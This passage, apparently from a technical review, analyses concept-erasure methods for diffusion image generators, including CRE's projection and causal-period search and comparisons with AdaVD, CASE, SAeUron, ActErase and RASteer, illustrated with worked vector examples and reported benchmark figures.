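The CRE paper supports its use of projection with sample images. Dong and colleagues removed objects and styles with and without projection, and report that the images made with it have better overall quality and more intact backgrounds. They give no measurements for this comparison and do not state the step size used without projection. If that step was too large, a smaller one might have given much of the same improvement.

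In the comparison of CRE with ProtoRe on Kosmos-G, churches remained recognisable in 15.6 per cent of images after ProtoRe and in none after CRE. But the two methods differ in how they describe the concept and how they subtract it, so the improvement could come entirely from describing the concept with a picture instead of words. To isolate the effect of projection, a researcher would have to compare it with plain subtraction at several step sizes, using the same example picture for both.

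### Two protected concepts in one request

If a request triggers more than one edit, CRE calculates each projection from the original $A$ and subtracts their sum. This works when the steering vectors are at right angles, but if they overlap, CRE removes their shared part twice.

Suppose $A$ is (2, 0, 5) and the two concept vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The projection of $A$ onto the first is (2, 0, 0) and onto the second is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting both leaves (−1, −1, 5), which points partly against each concept vector. The correct method is to subtract the projection of $A$ onto the span of the two vectors, which is the set of all their linear combinations. Here the span covers the first two coordinates, so the result is (0, 0, 5).

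Applying the edits one after the other is unreliable because the result can depend on their order. Removing (1, 0, 0) and then (1, 1, 0) happens to give (0, 0, 5), but the reverse order gives (0, −1, 5).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, correct for the overlap in their method, AdaVD. They use Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, a standard procedure, to replace the concept vectors with vectors at right angles to each other that have the same span. In the example, the procedure keeps (1, 0, 0) and subtracts the shared part from (1, 1, 0), leaving (0, 1, 0). Projections onto these two vectors don't overlap, so subtracting their sum doesn't remove any part twice.

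An operator could easily add this step to CRE, but it can remove too much when two listed styles are very similar. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) are almost the same, but together they span the first two coordinates. Removing that span from (2, 3, 5) leaves (0, 0, 5), so the 3 is lost even though both styles lie almost entirely along the first coordinate. Wang and colleagues assume that the concepts on a list differ in meaning, which may not be true of a list of illustrators.

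The multiple-style experiment in the CRE paper doesn't test for double removal. The list had four styles, but each request contained a reference picture in only one of them, so a correct classifier would have switched on only one edit.

### When wanted content lies in the same direction

Projection assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the content the user wants is mostly orthogonal to it. Either assumption may not hold for a style taken from one picture.

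Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe in *ActErase* that a model's activations consist mostly of generic content, and only a small part represents any given concept. This is a difficulty for CRE because its steering vector is the complete attention output for the example picture, which includes the generic part. Suppose three numbers represent generic content, the style and the subject, with $A = (10, 1, 3)$ and a steering vector of (10, 2, 0). The projection is about (9.8, 2.0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0.2, −1.0, 3). CRE would have removed almost all the generic content, and more of the style than was present.

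The CRE paper doesn't report how large the generic part is in Kosmos-G. Its sample images are coherent, so the network evidently still works despite the loss, perhaps because each layer adds its attention output to features it already has. Deriving the direction by contrasting examples with and without the style should cancel much of the generic part.

Wanted content can also overlap with the direction of the protected concept itself. Suppose the subject the user wants lies along (1, 0) and the protected style along (1, 1). An output of (2, 0) contains only the subject, but projection subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). This halves the subject's strength and adds an unwanted component of −1 along the second axis.

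Wu and colleagues measured this kind of overlap between two cartoon characters. At its default threshold, CASteer's rule, using a direction meant to erase Sonic, acted on 65 per cent of the activations for Snoopy, which it should have left alone, and missed 21 per cent of those for Sonic. In a sample image, erasing Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog. Erasing Rembrandt with CASteer also substantially changed images in the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso.

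RASteer, their improved version, takes a list of concepts to keep. Before erasing a direction, it removes any part of that direction shared with those concepts. In the example above, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), so the edit no longer affects the subject at (2, 0). But an image in the protected style, at (1, 1), ends up at (1, 0) instead of zero, because the part it shares with the subject remains. Wu and colleagues saw this with Snoopy, who was still recognisable in a sample image after they erased him using a direction with all of the shared part removed.

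RASteer's compromise depends on the overlap $o$, the fraction of the direction's squared length that it shares with the kept concepts. RASteer removes a fraction $1-o$ of the shared part. In the example, $o$ is 0.5, so (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1).

| Shared part removed from the direction | Snoopy still recognised | Van Gogh still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 51.7% |
| All | 12.1% | 11.2% |
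| A fraction $1-o$ | 10.8% | 32.9% |

Protecting other concepts made the erasure stronger as well as more selective, presumably because the direction became more specific to its target. The compromise looks clearly worse than full removal for Van Gogh. But Wu and colleagues point out that CLIP similarity between the images and prompts naming Van Gogh gave the opposite ranking, so the style may have survived in a form the classifier didn't detect.

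RASteer gets its list of concepts to keep from text prompts that the operator writes in advance. With CRE, when a user asks the model to repaint image 1 in the style of image 2, image 1 already shows what the user wants to keep. The operator might be able to compute the attention output for image 1 alone and protect its direction in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### AdaVD and the attention values

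AdaVD edits the value vectors $V$, which determine what a concept looks like in the image, before the layer averages them. For each concept, it encodes the name and takes the vector of the last word, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". It then projects this vector out of the value vector of every token in the user's prompt except the start marker.

A layer's output is a weighted average of its values, so removing one fixed direction from every value is the same as removing it from the output. Up to this point, AdaVD therefore does nearly the same thing as CRE. The advantage of acting earlier is that AdaVD can treat each token differently. Wang and colleagues found that full projection sometimes removes too much, so they multiply the part to be removed by

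$$\delta = \frac{s}{1+e^{-p(\cos-\epsilon)}}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the token's value vector and the concept's, and $s$, $p$ and $\epsilon$ are settings. The factor is close to zero for tokens that have little to do with the concept and rises towards $s$ for tokens that closely match it. CRE can't make this distinction because the layer has already mixed the tokens by the time it acts. With Kosmos-G the distinction would be less sharp than with a text prompt, since its language model lets words and pictures influence one another before they reach cross-attention.

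In Wang and colleagues' own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, AdaVD preserved other styles very well. They compared images from before and after the edit using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are. When they erased Van Gogh, images in Monet's style had an FID of 2.7 with AdaVD and 69.8 with MACE, a weight-editing method. Images also matched prompts naming Van Gogh less closely with AdaVD than with MACE.

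Later tests of AdaVD were less favourable. In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check for each artist's style in images generated from 10,000 prompts per artist. AdaVD reduced detection of Van Gogh's style from 67.9 to 18.9 per cent, but of Picasso's only from 58.5 to 51.8 per cent. With prompts designed to get around the defence, detection of Van Gogh's style was still 56.0 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent without any defence.

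The evidence on AdaVD's image quality is contradictory. Moon and colleagues tested it on ordinary captions using FID, which measures the distance from real photographs. They report an FID of about 14 after erasing a style, close to the unedited model's 13. Sun and colleagues report values from 167 to 220 for the same task and the same version of Stable Diffusion. Sun and colleagues' images also barely matched their captions, which suggests a problem with their setup. But in a separate test by Moon and colleagues, AdaVD also scored badly on styles it should have kept, so the method may be sensitive to its configuration.

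### Building the projection into the weights

Moon and colleagues' method, CASE, makes the projection permanent. To find the directions for an artist, they run the generator on six short prompts, such as "painting by Van Gogh", each with ten random starting points and ten denoising steps. They average the attention output over the image at every cross-attention layer, which gives 600 vectors per layer. They then use a standard matrix decomposition to find enough main directions to account for 95 per cent of the variation in these vectors. They do the same for the artists they want to keep.

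If $P_F$ projects onto the directions to forget and $P_R$ onto those to retain, the edit is

$$E = I - P_F\,(I - P_R)$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. Reading from the right, $E$ sets aside whatever lies in the retained directions, finds the part of the remainder that lies in the forgotten ones, and subtracts it. Moon and colleagues multiply the layer's key and value weights by $E$. From then on, the model carries out the projection without extra code or computing time.

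With a subject to retain along (1, 0) and a style to forget along (1, 1), $E$ leaves the subject untouched but reduces the style only to (0.5, 0.5). Wu and colleagues found the same conflict with Snoopy. In practice, CASE reduced detection of Van Gogh from 67.9 to 12.3 per cent and of Picasso from 58.5 to 28.1 per cent. When prompts asked for the other artists in the set, their detection fell only from 63.6 to 60.1 per cent on average. Without a list of concepts to retain, CASE suppressed its targets almost completely but did much more damage to similar concepts.

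Erasing more styles also makes the model worse at following prompts for the styles that remain. When Moon and colleagues erased styles without a retain list, the score for how well images matched prompts in the remaining styles fell from 25.1 with one erased style to 19.6 with 100. Each additional erased style can remove more directions from the model.

In another experiment, they trained simple classifiers to recognise a concept in differently worded prompts, using either text encodings or attention outputs. With six example vectors each, the classifiers recognised the concept in 12 per cent of the new prompts using text encodings and 64 per cent using attention outputs. This supports CRE's choice to describe a concept by its attention output. When they derived the directions from a single denoising step instead of ten, the edit removed very little. The right direction may change with the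 noise level, which CRE handles by recalculating its steering vector during denoising.

Like other weight edits, CASE stays in place when someone downloads the model, but it affects every request. Moon and colleagues tested it only with text prompts. Kosmos-G uses the same key and value weights for text and pictures, so the edit would apply to both. However, directions found from an artist's name might not match those that a painting activates.

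### Sparse autoencoder features

Splitting the model's activations into more meaningful parts first might make a style easier to remove. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. The paper trains one autoencoder for styles and one for objects on the output of cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion, using 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps.

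To find the features for a style, the method takes each feature's share of all activity on prompts with the style and subtracts its share on prompts without it. If a feature accounts for 6 per cent of activity on Van Gogh prompts and 0.5 per cent on the others, its score is 0.055. A feature that accounts for 5 per cent in both cases gets a score of zero, which keeps generic content out of the selection. Only a few features get high scores.

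During generation, the autoencoder splits each activation vector into features. If a selected feature $f_i$ is more active than its average over a set of validation prompts, SAeUron multiplies it by $\gamma\mu_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its average activity on the concept and $\gamma$ is negative. Like CASteer at a strength of 2, this reverses the concept instead of deleting it. The autoencoder then turns the features back into an activation vector, and SAeUron adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that its errors don't affect the image.

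The method depends on how well the dictionary matches the concept. *SAEmnesia* (2025) notes that SAeUron's training uses no concept labels, so one concept may be spread over several features. When Wu and colleagues used SAeUron to erase Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still recognised the style in 98.8 per cent of images, down from 99.6 per cent. Cywiński and Deja had evaluated SAeUron on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for a benchmark of 50 styles, so a mismatch between autoencoder and model may explain the failure. The same problem could arise with a little-known illustrator whose style was absent from the autoencoder's training data.

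### Replacing activations instead of subtracting from them

ActErase, Sun and colleagues' method, puts something else in the concept's place. It works on the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the image separately after attention has combined information from the prompt. Sun and colleagues run the model on a prompt with the concept and on an unrelated prompt, and score how important each activation is in the two runs. A mask $M$ selects activations that matter in the unrelated run but matter even more in the run with the concept. During generation, the method overwrites these and leaves the rest alone:

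$$x' = M\odot x_{\text{avg}} + (1-M)\odot x$$

Here $x$ is the current activation vector, $x_{\text{avg}}$ is an average from the unrelated runs, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. If several concepts select the same activation, ActErase averages their replacements, which prevents it from removing the same thing twice, as can happen with CRE.

The mask is needed to preserve image quality. In a test on nudity, replacing every activation removed the concept completely but raised the FID from 17.0 to 84.6, a severe loss of quality. With the mask at its normal setting, 1.9 per cent of images still contained nudity and the FID was 16.7.

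For styles, Sun and colleagues used 50 prompts per artist and checked whether a classifier put the right artist first, or among its first five guesses:

| Artist | First guess, before and after | First five guesses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 80% → 0% | 96% → 10% |
| Picasso | 20% → 0% | 100% → 30% |
| Leonardo da Vinci | 0% → 0% | 26% → 2% |

The results for Van Gogh are strong, though the sample is so small that each image counts for two percentage points. Picasso's style was still among the classifier's top five guesses for nearly a third of the images. The classifier was so poor at recognising Leonardo's style that the results for him are weak evidence. Image quality stayed about the same for all three.

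An operator could use ActErase on reference pictures by replacing the pair of prompts with two versions of a request, one with the protected picture and one without. Sun and colleagues tested only text prompts.

They also tried their method on cross-attention, where CRE operates. On a set of prompts that tend to produce nudity, replacing feed-forward activations reduced the number of exposed body parts from 665 to 6, but replacing cross-attention activations reduced it only to 206. They used the same settings for both, which may have put cross-attention at a disadvantage. In Wu and colleagues' test on prompts from the same benchmark, two methods that edit only cross-attention reduced the count from 612 to 24 (CASteer) and 13 (RASteer).

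## Choosing the layers and denoising steps to edit

The projection formula specifies what CRE subtracts from an attention output, but a U-Net produces many such outputs at every denoising step, and an operator has to decide which of them to edit. Dong and colleagues describe an edit by four choices:

| Choice | Symbol | What CRE uses |
|---|---|---|
| Editing function | $\Phi$ | Projection away from the steering vector |
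| Layers | $\mathcal{L}$ | Every cross-attention layer |
| Positions | $\mathcal{P}$ | Apparently every cell of the image |
| Timesteps | $\mathcal{T}$ | One unbroken run of steps for each concept |

Frameworks for editing language models already included the first three, and Dong and colleagues added timesteps. Their framework lets an operator choose positions by selecting tokens in a text prompt or using a mask to select part of a picture, but they don't describe using a mask in their experiments. A mask could help block an object such as a church, because edits to cells far from the church mostly risk damaging other content. It would help less with a style, since brushwork usually covers the whole image.

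### Why CRE edits cross-attention

CRE edits every cross-attention layer, so it covers every point where a reference image can enter the U-Net. Dong and colleagues also plotted the attention maps and saw concepts from the prompt in them.

The choice of layers to edit depends on the choice of steps. CRE does not edit the self-attention and convolution layers, which process whatever the image already contains. If a style enters during an unedited step, these layers can spread it, and later edits then start from an image that is already partly in that style.

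Editing a layer needs little extra computation. CRE reuses the queries that the layer has already calculated. The keys and values for the example picture stay the same throughout generation, so an operator can compute them once for each layer and store them. The edit then adds one more attention calculation and a projection.

### What forms early and what forms late

Dong and colleagues take their account of timing from Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), who changed one word of a prompt while Stable Diffusion was generating the image, in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They began with two balls on a street, switched to pyramids after the first few steps, and later switched to a word for something fluffy. The result kept the layout and background of the ball picture but had fluffy pyramids in place of the balls. They concluded, from example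 images alone, that the early steps set the layout, the middle steps set the shapes of objects, and the last steps set fine details such as texture.

Dong and colleagues infer from this that a protected object or style forms during only part of the denoising process. Editing the other steps would waste computation and could damage the rest of the image, so they look for the shortest run of steps where editing still removes the concept.

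### The causal period

They call this run the concept's causal period. Let $F(w)$ be the discriminator's confidence that concept $k$ is visible in an image that the model generated with edits during window $w$. A low value means that the edits worked. A window $w^*$ is the causal period if

$$F(w) \ge F(w^*) + \delta_k \quad\text{for every other window } w \text{ with } |w| \le |w^*|$$

where $|w|$ is the number of steps in the window and $\delta_k$ is a small constant. In words, no other window of the same length or shorter removes the concept as well, and each falls short by at least $\delta_k$. (Dong and colleagues write the length as the end step minus the start step. This is negative when $t$ counts down, so it is safer to count the steps.)

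The definition identifies the best window of a given length but not how long the window should be. Suppose the best 10-step window leaves a confidence of 0.30, the best 20-step window leaves 0.05, and editing all 50 steps leaves 0.02. With $\delta_k$ at zero, all three can satisfy the definition. An operator would do better to look for the shortest window that removes the concept almost as well as editing every step. The paper's search procedure does roughly this.

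### The assess-with-exclusion search

The search starts with edits at every step. It drops the edit at the noisiest step, $t = T$, generates again and checks the discriminator's confidence. If the confidence has risen by no more than $\delta_k$, that edit was unnecessary, and the search drops the next one. If it has risen by more, the concept has started to return, so the search restores the edit it just dropped and starts the window at that step. It then repeats this from the other end, starting at $t = 1$.

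Here is an invented example with ten steps and a threshold of 0.05:

| Steps edited | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.02 | Starting point |
| 9 to 1 | 0.03 | Continue |
| 8 to 1 | 0.31 | The concept returns, so the window starts at step 9 |
| 9 to 2 | 0.03 | Continue |
| 9 to 3 | 0.04 | Continue |
| 9 to 4 | 0.40 | The concept returns, so the window ends at step 3 |

CRE would then edit steps 9 to 3 for this concept.

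A 50-step run has $2^{50}-1$, or about $10^{15}$, possible sets of steps to edit. Only $50 \times 51 / 2 = 1{,}275$ of these are unbroken windows. Assess-with-exclusion needs at most 52 comparisons, because its two passes together can't remove more than all 50 steps. Dong and colleagues' pseudocode calculates both scores in each comparison, which takes roughly 100 trials, but storing the previous score would cut that number by about half.

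The saving over testing all 1,275 unbroken windows matters less than it seems, because the operator runs the search only once per concept, before the service goes live. One image per trial would be unreliable. If each trial uses 20 images, at about 2.5 seconds per image (the speed Dong and colleagues report for CRE), assess-with-exclusion takes about 45 minutes and testing every unbroken window takes about 17 hours. Testing only the 55 windows that begin and end at multiples of five steps takes no longer than assess-with-exclusion.

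A wider search has other advantages. Assess-with-exclusion stops at the first step that appears to matter, so one unlucky set of images can end it too soon. Its result can also depend on which end it starts from. If editing either the first or second half of the steps is enough to remove a style, the search will discard whichever half it starts with. Dong and colleagues start at the noisy end because each step depends on the image from the step before, so dropping late edits can't change the earlier part of the process.

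The search also measures only whether the concept has returned, not whether a shorter window improves the image, even though one reason to shorten the window is to protect the rest of the image. An operator could score each window on both, for instance by also measuring how well the images match the user's text.

### Why the pseudocode never shortens the window

The text of the CRE paper and its pseudocode give different rules for dropping an edit. The text allows a small loss:

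$$F(w_{\text{shorter}}) - F(w_{\text{current}}) < \delta_k$$

The pseudocode requires an improvement:

$$F(w_{\text{shorter}}) + \delta_k \le F(w_{\text{current}})$$

Under the second rule, the shorter window must remove the concept better than the longer one by at least $\delta_k$. This resembles the definition of the causal period, in which the chosen window outperforms every other window by that margin, and the pseudocode may be based on that definition. But the rule defeats the purpose of the search, which is to find edits that make no difference.

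The loop also begins at $t = T$, where the "shorter" window is identical to the current one. In the ten-step example, the first pass tests whether 0.02 + 0.05 is at most 0.02. This is false, so the pass stops immediately, and the second pass stops in the same way. The pseudocode therefore returns the whole process as the causal period for any positive threshold.

Dong and colleagues set $\delta_k$ to zero in their experiments, which avoids the immediate stop. At zero, the two rules differ only in how they treat a tie. But the search then ends at the slightest increase in confidence, so in the example it would reject the window from 9 to 1 because 0.03 is more than 0.02. Their published windows leave out more than 20 steps in a row at one end, which would require that confidence never rose during those trials. That is possible if the discriminator's score was already at or near zero, or they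 may have run a more tolerant version of the search, but they don't publish the scores.

An implementation should use the rule in the text with a small positive threshold, but compare each window with the original one, in which every step has an edit. If it compares each window only with the previous one, small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.05, five successive losses of 0.04 would raise the confidence from 0.02 to 0.22 without stopping the search.

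### The published windows and their cost

Dong and colleagues show four examples with their windows, which are [1, 22] and [3, 19] for objects and [1, 21] and [4, 28] for styles. The windows contain 17 to 25 steps of what appears to be a 50-step run, so CRE skips half to two thirds of the steps.

The paper doesn't say whether these numbers count from the start or the end of denoising. In the equations, $t$ counts down to 1, so [1, 22] would mean the last 22 steps. However, a plot of the attention maps labels the first denoising step, $t = T$, as image 00. The windows probably use the same numbering, in which case [1, 22] covers most of the first half of the process. If so, a programmer who reads the numbers as values of $t$ would edit the wrong half. The attention maps are also consistent with editing early in the process, since the maps with and without CRE look somewhat alike at the first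 step but quite different after a few steps.

To check whether the position of the window matters, Dong and colleagues generated images for one object request using six windows of equal length, from [0, 17] to [33, 50]. Keeping the length fixed is a sensible control, because a longer window might work better simply by including more edits. But they tested only one request and give no classifier scores, so the comparison can't establish how much choosing the window carefully helps.

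Generating 100 images with Kosmos-G took 226 seconds without CRE and 246 seconds with it, an increase of about 9 per cent, or 0.2 seconds per image. If the added time is proportional to the number of edited steps, editing all 50 would add between 40 and 60 seconds per 100 images instead of 20. Editing only during the causal period therefore saves at most about 0.4 seconds per image, and only on requests that the discriminator flags. Limiting damage to the image is a stronger reason to edit fewer steps, but the paper does not measure that damage separately.

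The causal period is also optional. Dong and colleagues leave it out of their description of CRE in their conference slides. An operator could start by editing every step, then shorten the period once they have an image quality test to guide the choice.

### When a style can still be added or removed

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) later measured the timing of concepts more systematically in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They started with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched at a chosen step to one that added a concept, such as "old". A vision-language model then checked whether the concept appeared in the final image. They did this for about 800 descriptions and five generators, with 100 random starting points each. They also ran the reverse test, removing a concept that was in the starting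 prompt.

The two experiments correspond to the end and the start of the CRE window. When CRE stops editing, the reference picture starts to influence an image that has developed without the protected concept, much as if someone had added the concept to the prompt at that point. CRE can therefore stop safely once it is too late to add the concept by changing the prompt. If CRE starts late, the concept may already be in the image, as in the reverse experiment, so the edits should start while a prompt change could still remove it.

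Sammani and colleagues found that style, colour, weather and time of day could be added only early in denoising, age and gender until about the middle, and accessories for longer still. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the chance of adding an accessory fell to 50 per cent at about step 27 of 50, with 46 per cent of the process remaining. Removing a concept stopped working considerably earlier than adding one, although the researchers consider their measure of removal less reliable.

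For a style, these results suggest that the edits should start almost immediately and can stop fairly early. This fits CRE's style windows, [1, 21] and [4, 28], if the numbers count from the noisy end. It fits less well with Dong and colleagues' reason for using windows, which is that colour and texture appear late. If that were the main factor, the style windows should be clearly later than the object windows, but [1, 21] is almost identical to the object window [1, 22]. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a word from the prompt is a weaker change than subtracting the concept at every step, so CRE may still work at steps where changing the prompt no longer does.

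Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, came to a different conclusion about style. They trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations at the beginning, middle and end of denoising, then strengthened features associated with a cartoon look, beach scenes or paintings. Early changes altered the composition without producing the intended style. Middle changes produced the style without altering the composition, and late changes affected only minor textures. Their middle stage covers about steps 20 to 40 of 50, which barely overlaps with CRE's style windows.

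The disagreement may come from the strength of the two interventions. Sammani and colleagues replaced the whole prompt for all the remaining steps, while Tinaz and colleagues adjusted one feature in one block of the U-Net during a single stage. They note that the U-Net's shortcuts between layers let information bypass the edited block. A small early edit towards a cartoon look might also fade before the model generates the details. The two groups may also mean different things by style. The difference between a sketch and a photograph affects the whole image, whereas a sandy texture is a local detail. An illustrator's style can include both, so choosing the steps at which to edit it requires a test rather than a general rule about styles.

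Tinaz and colleagues also found that after a single step, when nothing recognisable was visible, they could use a model's activations to predict roughly where objects would appear. The predicted regions overlapped with the real ones by about 26 per cent (the shared area divided by the combined area). An operator who wanted to limit CRE to the part of the image containing a church would therefore have only a rough mask for the earliest edits.

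The subject of the image also affects the timing. Sammani and colleagues could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, and they had to start especially early for unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room. A window that works for a duck in a protected style might therefore fail for a cathedral, so the operator should run the search on varied subjects. The right window also depends on the generator, since concepts become fixed earlier in some newer models.

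Early edits alter more of the original image. When Sammani and colleagues used their method to edit images, a measure of similarity to the original fell from 0.93 for late edits to 0.77 for very early ones, while the intended change became stronger. The lower similarity matters less for blocking than for photo editing because the user never sees the unedited image, so a different composition is acceptable as long as the result still matches the request.

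### Removing a concept and finding where it is stored

The word "causal" in CRE refers to causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a network carry a piece of information. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They first generated an image normally, such as a house in the style of Van Gogh. They then added noise to the encoding of the artist's name, which made the style disappear. Next, they repeated the noisy run but copied in one layer's activations from the normal run at every denoising step. If the style came back, they counted that layer as causal.

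Basu and colleagues found that the causal layers in the U-Net were widely scattered and differed between kinds of concept. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers were mostly not causal, although Dong and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues when explaining why CRE edits those layers. In the text encoder, a single layer was causal for everything Basu and colleagues tested. Editing that layer's weights removed styles, but editing other layers of the text encoder did not.

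A second experiment is more favourable to cross-attention. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) reports that causal tracing no longer found a single causal layer in the text encoders of two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. The researchers therefore tried LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while two receive "a house in the style of a painting". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two layers, starting with the eighth, was enough to remove a style. SD-XL required changing it for three of the 70 cross-attention layers. Five human raters compared 132 pairs of images from several models and confirmed the intended change in 93 per cent of cases.

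The two results are compatible because causal tracing tests whether restoring one layer is enough to bring a style back, while LocoGen tests whether the style survives without a few layers. Suppose a style appears only if layers 8 and 9 both carry it. Restoring either one alone would do nothing, so causal tracing would identify neither, but changing the prompt for both would remove the style. CRE also works by removal, so LocoGen's result is the more relevant evidence. The same layers may also control style in Kosmos-G, because it uses the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and they controlled style in OpenJourney, a fine-tuned model with a similar design.

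CRE's search is causal in that it involves changing the edits and observing the effect on the image. If the concept returns when the edits at certain steps stop, those edits were needed under the test conditions, but the model doesn't necessarily store or create the concept at those steps. For example, an early edit could change the layout so much that the image no longer contains anything suited to the style.

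Research on language models gives good reason to distinguish where information is stored from where it is best edited. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in the model GPT-J and then tried to change each fact by editing different layers. Some layers were easier to edit than others, regardless of where the fact appeared to be stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

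In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined inference-time intervention, a method for making language models more truthful. The original edits worked much better on the 16 selected attention heads than on random ones. But when the researchers optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well. When they edited single heads chosen at random, five of the 24 edits worked as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited location is special.

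Researchers disagree in a similar way about pictures that image generators have memorised. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports that memorisation is confined to a small set of neurons, which developers can remove. *Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes this, partly because different methods select different weights for the same picture.

Where a model stores a style matters less for CRE than for methods that change the weights, because the style comes from the user's picture and CRE only has to keep it out of the result. CRE edits every cross-attention layer, and Dong and colleagues don't test editing only some of them. Given the finding about random heads, an operator could compare editing the two layers that LocoGen identified for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with editing several random pairs and with editing every layer. If editing those two layers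 removed the style as effectively as editing all of them, CRE could skip the other layers, though other research suggests that style is spread more widely.

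## Separating an artist's style from the subject of the picture

A style is harder to block than an object because it affects the whole image rather than one part. It changes the colour, tone and brushwork of everything shown, including things the user is entitled to keep. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a study of concept erasure with sparse cross-attention weights, found that sparsity helped to erase styles but was often unnecessary for objects and celebrities. The paper suggests that the likely reason is how much of the image each concept affects, but does not test this.

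*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta et al., 2024) defines style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. Style and content overlap under this definition, because composition is also part of what a picture depicts.

### What one painting adds to the steering vector

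CRE builds its steering vector from one example picture, so the vector represents the picture's subject as well as its style. Suppose three numbers in the attention output stand for the style, a face and a duck, and the example is a portrait with the steering vector (2, 2, 0). Two users upload the portrait and ask for its style, one for a photograph of a woman and the other for a duck:

| Request | Before the edit | After projection | Ideal result |
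|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | (2, 4, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| A duck | (2, 0, 4) | (1, −1, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |

The edit removes three quarters of the woman's face and reverses the style, but on the duck it leaves half of the style in place. It is therefore too strong for the first request and too weak for the second, so no single change to its strength would correct both.

Kosmos-G seems to transfer content along with style. In one example from Dong and colleagues, two earlier defences removed the Disney style from a picture of a duck, but the duck still had brown hair, presumably from the reference picture.

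Developers of style-transfer tools have the opposite aim, since they want to keep the style and lose the subject, but they also have to separate the two. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (Lin, Wang and Zhao, 2026) describes a user who supplies a picture of a lighthouse, asks for a bird in the same style, and gets a tower-like building as well. Lin, Wang and Zhao trained their model, ProStyle, on 134,000 pairs of pictures that share a style but differ in subject and background. When they instead trained it with the same picture as both reference and target, the share of the reference's other objects that appeared in the output rose from 2.5 to 9.4 per cent, and a score for how faithfully the output showed the requested subject fell from 0.77 to 0.64. The model needed examples of the style on different subjects to learn which features belonged to the style, and a single painting can't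 provide them.

### Swapping one layer at a time

In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) propose CAPE, a method that isolates a style by comparing several prompts. They first tested whether erasing a style differs from erasing other concepts. Using SPEED, a method that edits a model's weights, they erased 73 artists' styles, 100 objects and 100 celebrities, and counted an erasure as successful if fewer than 3 of 100 images still showed the concept.

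For each concept, they took the original model and replaced just one of its 16 cross-attention layers with the edited version. The resulting drop in the concept's score measures that layer's contribution to the erasure. If $p_u$ is layer $u$'s share of all the contributions, the spread is

$$N = \frac{1}{16\sum_u p_u^2}$$

This equals 1 if all the layers contribute equally, and about 0.06 if one layer does everything.

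| | Styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread $N$ | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Share of the top layer | 20.9% | 26.2% | 72.4% |
| Share of the top three layers | 48.4% | 53.9% | 83.6% |
| Share of the top five layers | 65.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |

Multiplying $N$ by 16 gives a rough number of layers that matter: 11.2 for styles, 10.2 for objects and 3.7 for celebrities. Styles and objects differ by only about one layer, which is a weak basis for treating them as different kinds of concept. Celebrities differ from both by much more, but Zhang and colleagues scored celebrities with a face recogniser and everything else with CLIP, so some of that difference may come from the choice of measure. They also set negative contributions to zero, so random fluctuations in the score can only add to a layer's share. This makes any concept with a noisy score seem spread across more layers.

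The results appear to conflict with the LocoGen experiments, in which changing the prompt for two cross-attention layers was enough to remove a style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Tang and colleagues also found that the middle layers respond most to style. But LocoGen replaced the whole prompt in its two layers, whereas SPEED makes a limited change to each layer and relies on the combined effect. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each of SPEED's edits contributes to that effect, and a stronger edit to fewer layers might still succeed.

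### Side effects on distant styles

Zhang and colleagues also compared the side effects of erasing 50 styles and 50 objects. For each target, they chose 24 other concepts, eight closely related to it, eight moderately and eight distantly, and measured how much images of these concepts changed after the erasure.

If the damage were spread evenly, each group of eight would account for a third of it. The spread was almost even for styles, with 34.5 per cent in the close group and 32.5 per cent in the distant group. For objects, the figures were 39.4 and 29.4 per cent. A second way of measuring style gave similar results. These are shares of the damage, so they don't show that erasing a style does more harm in total.

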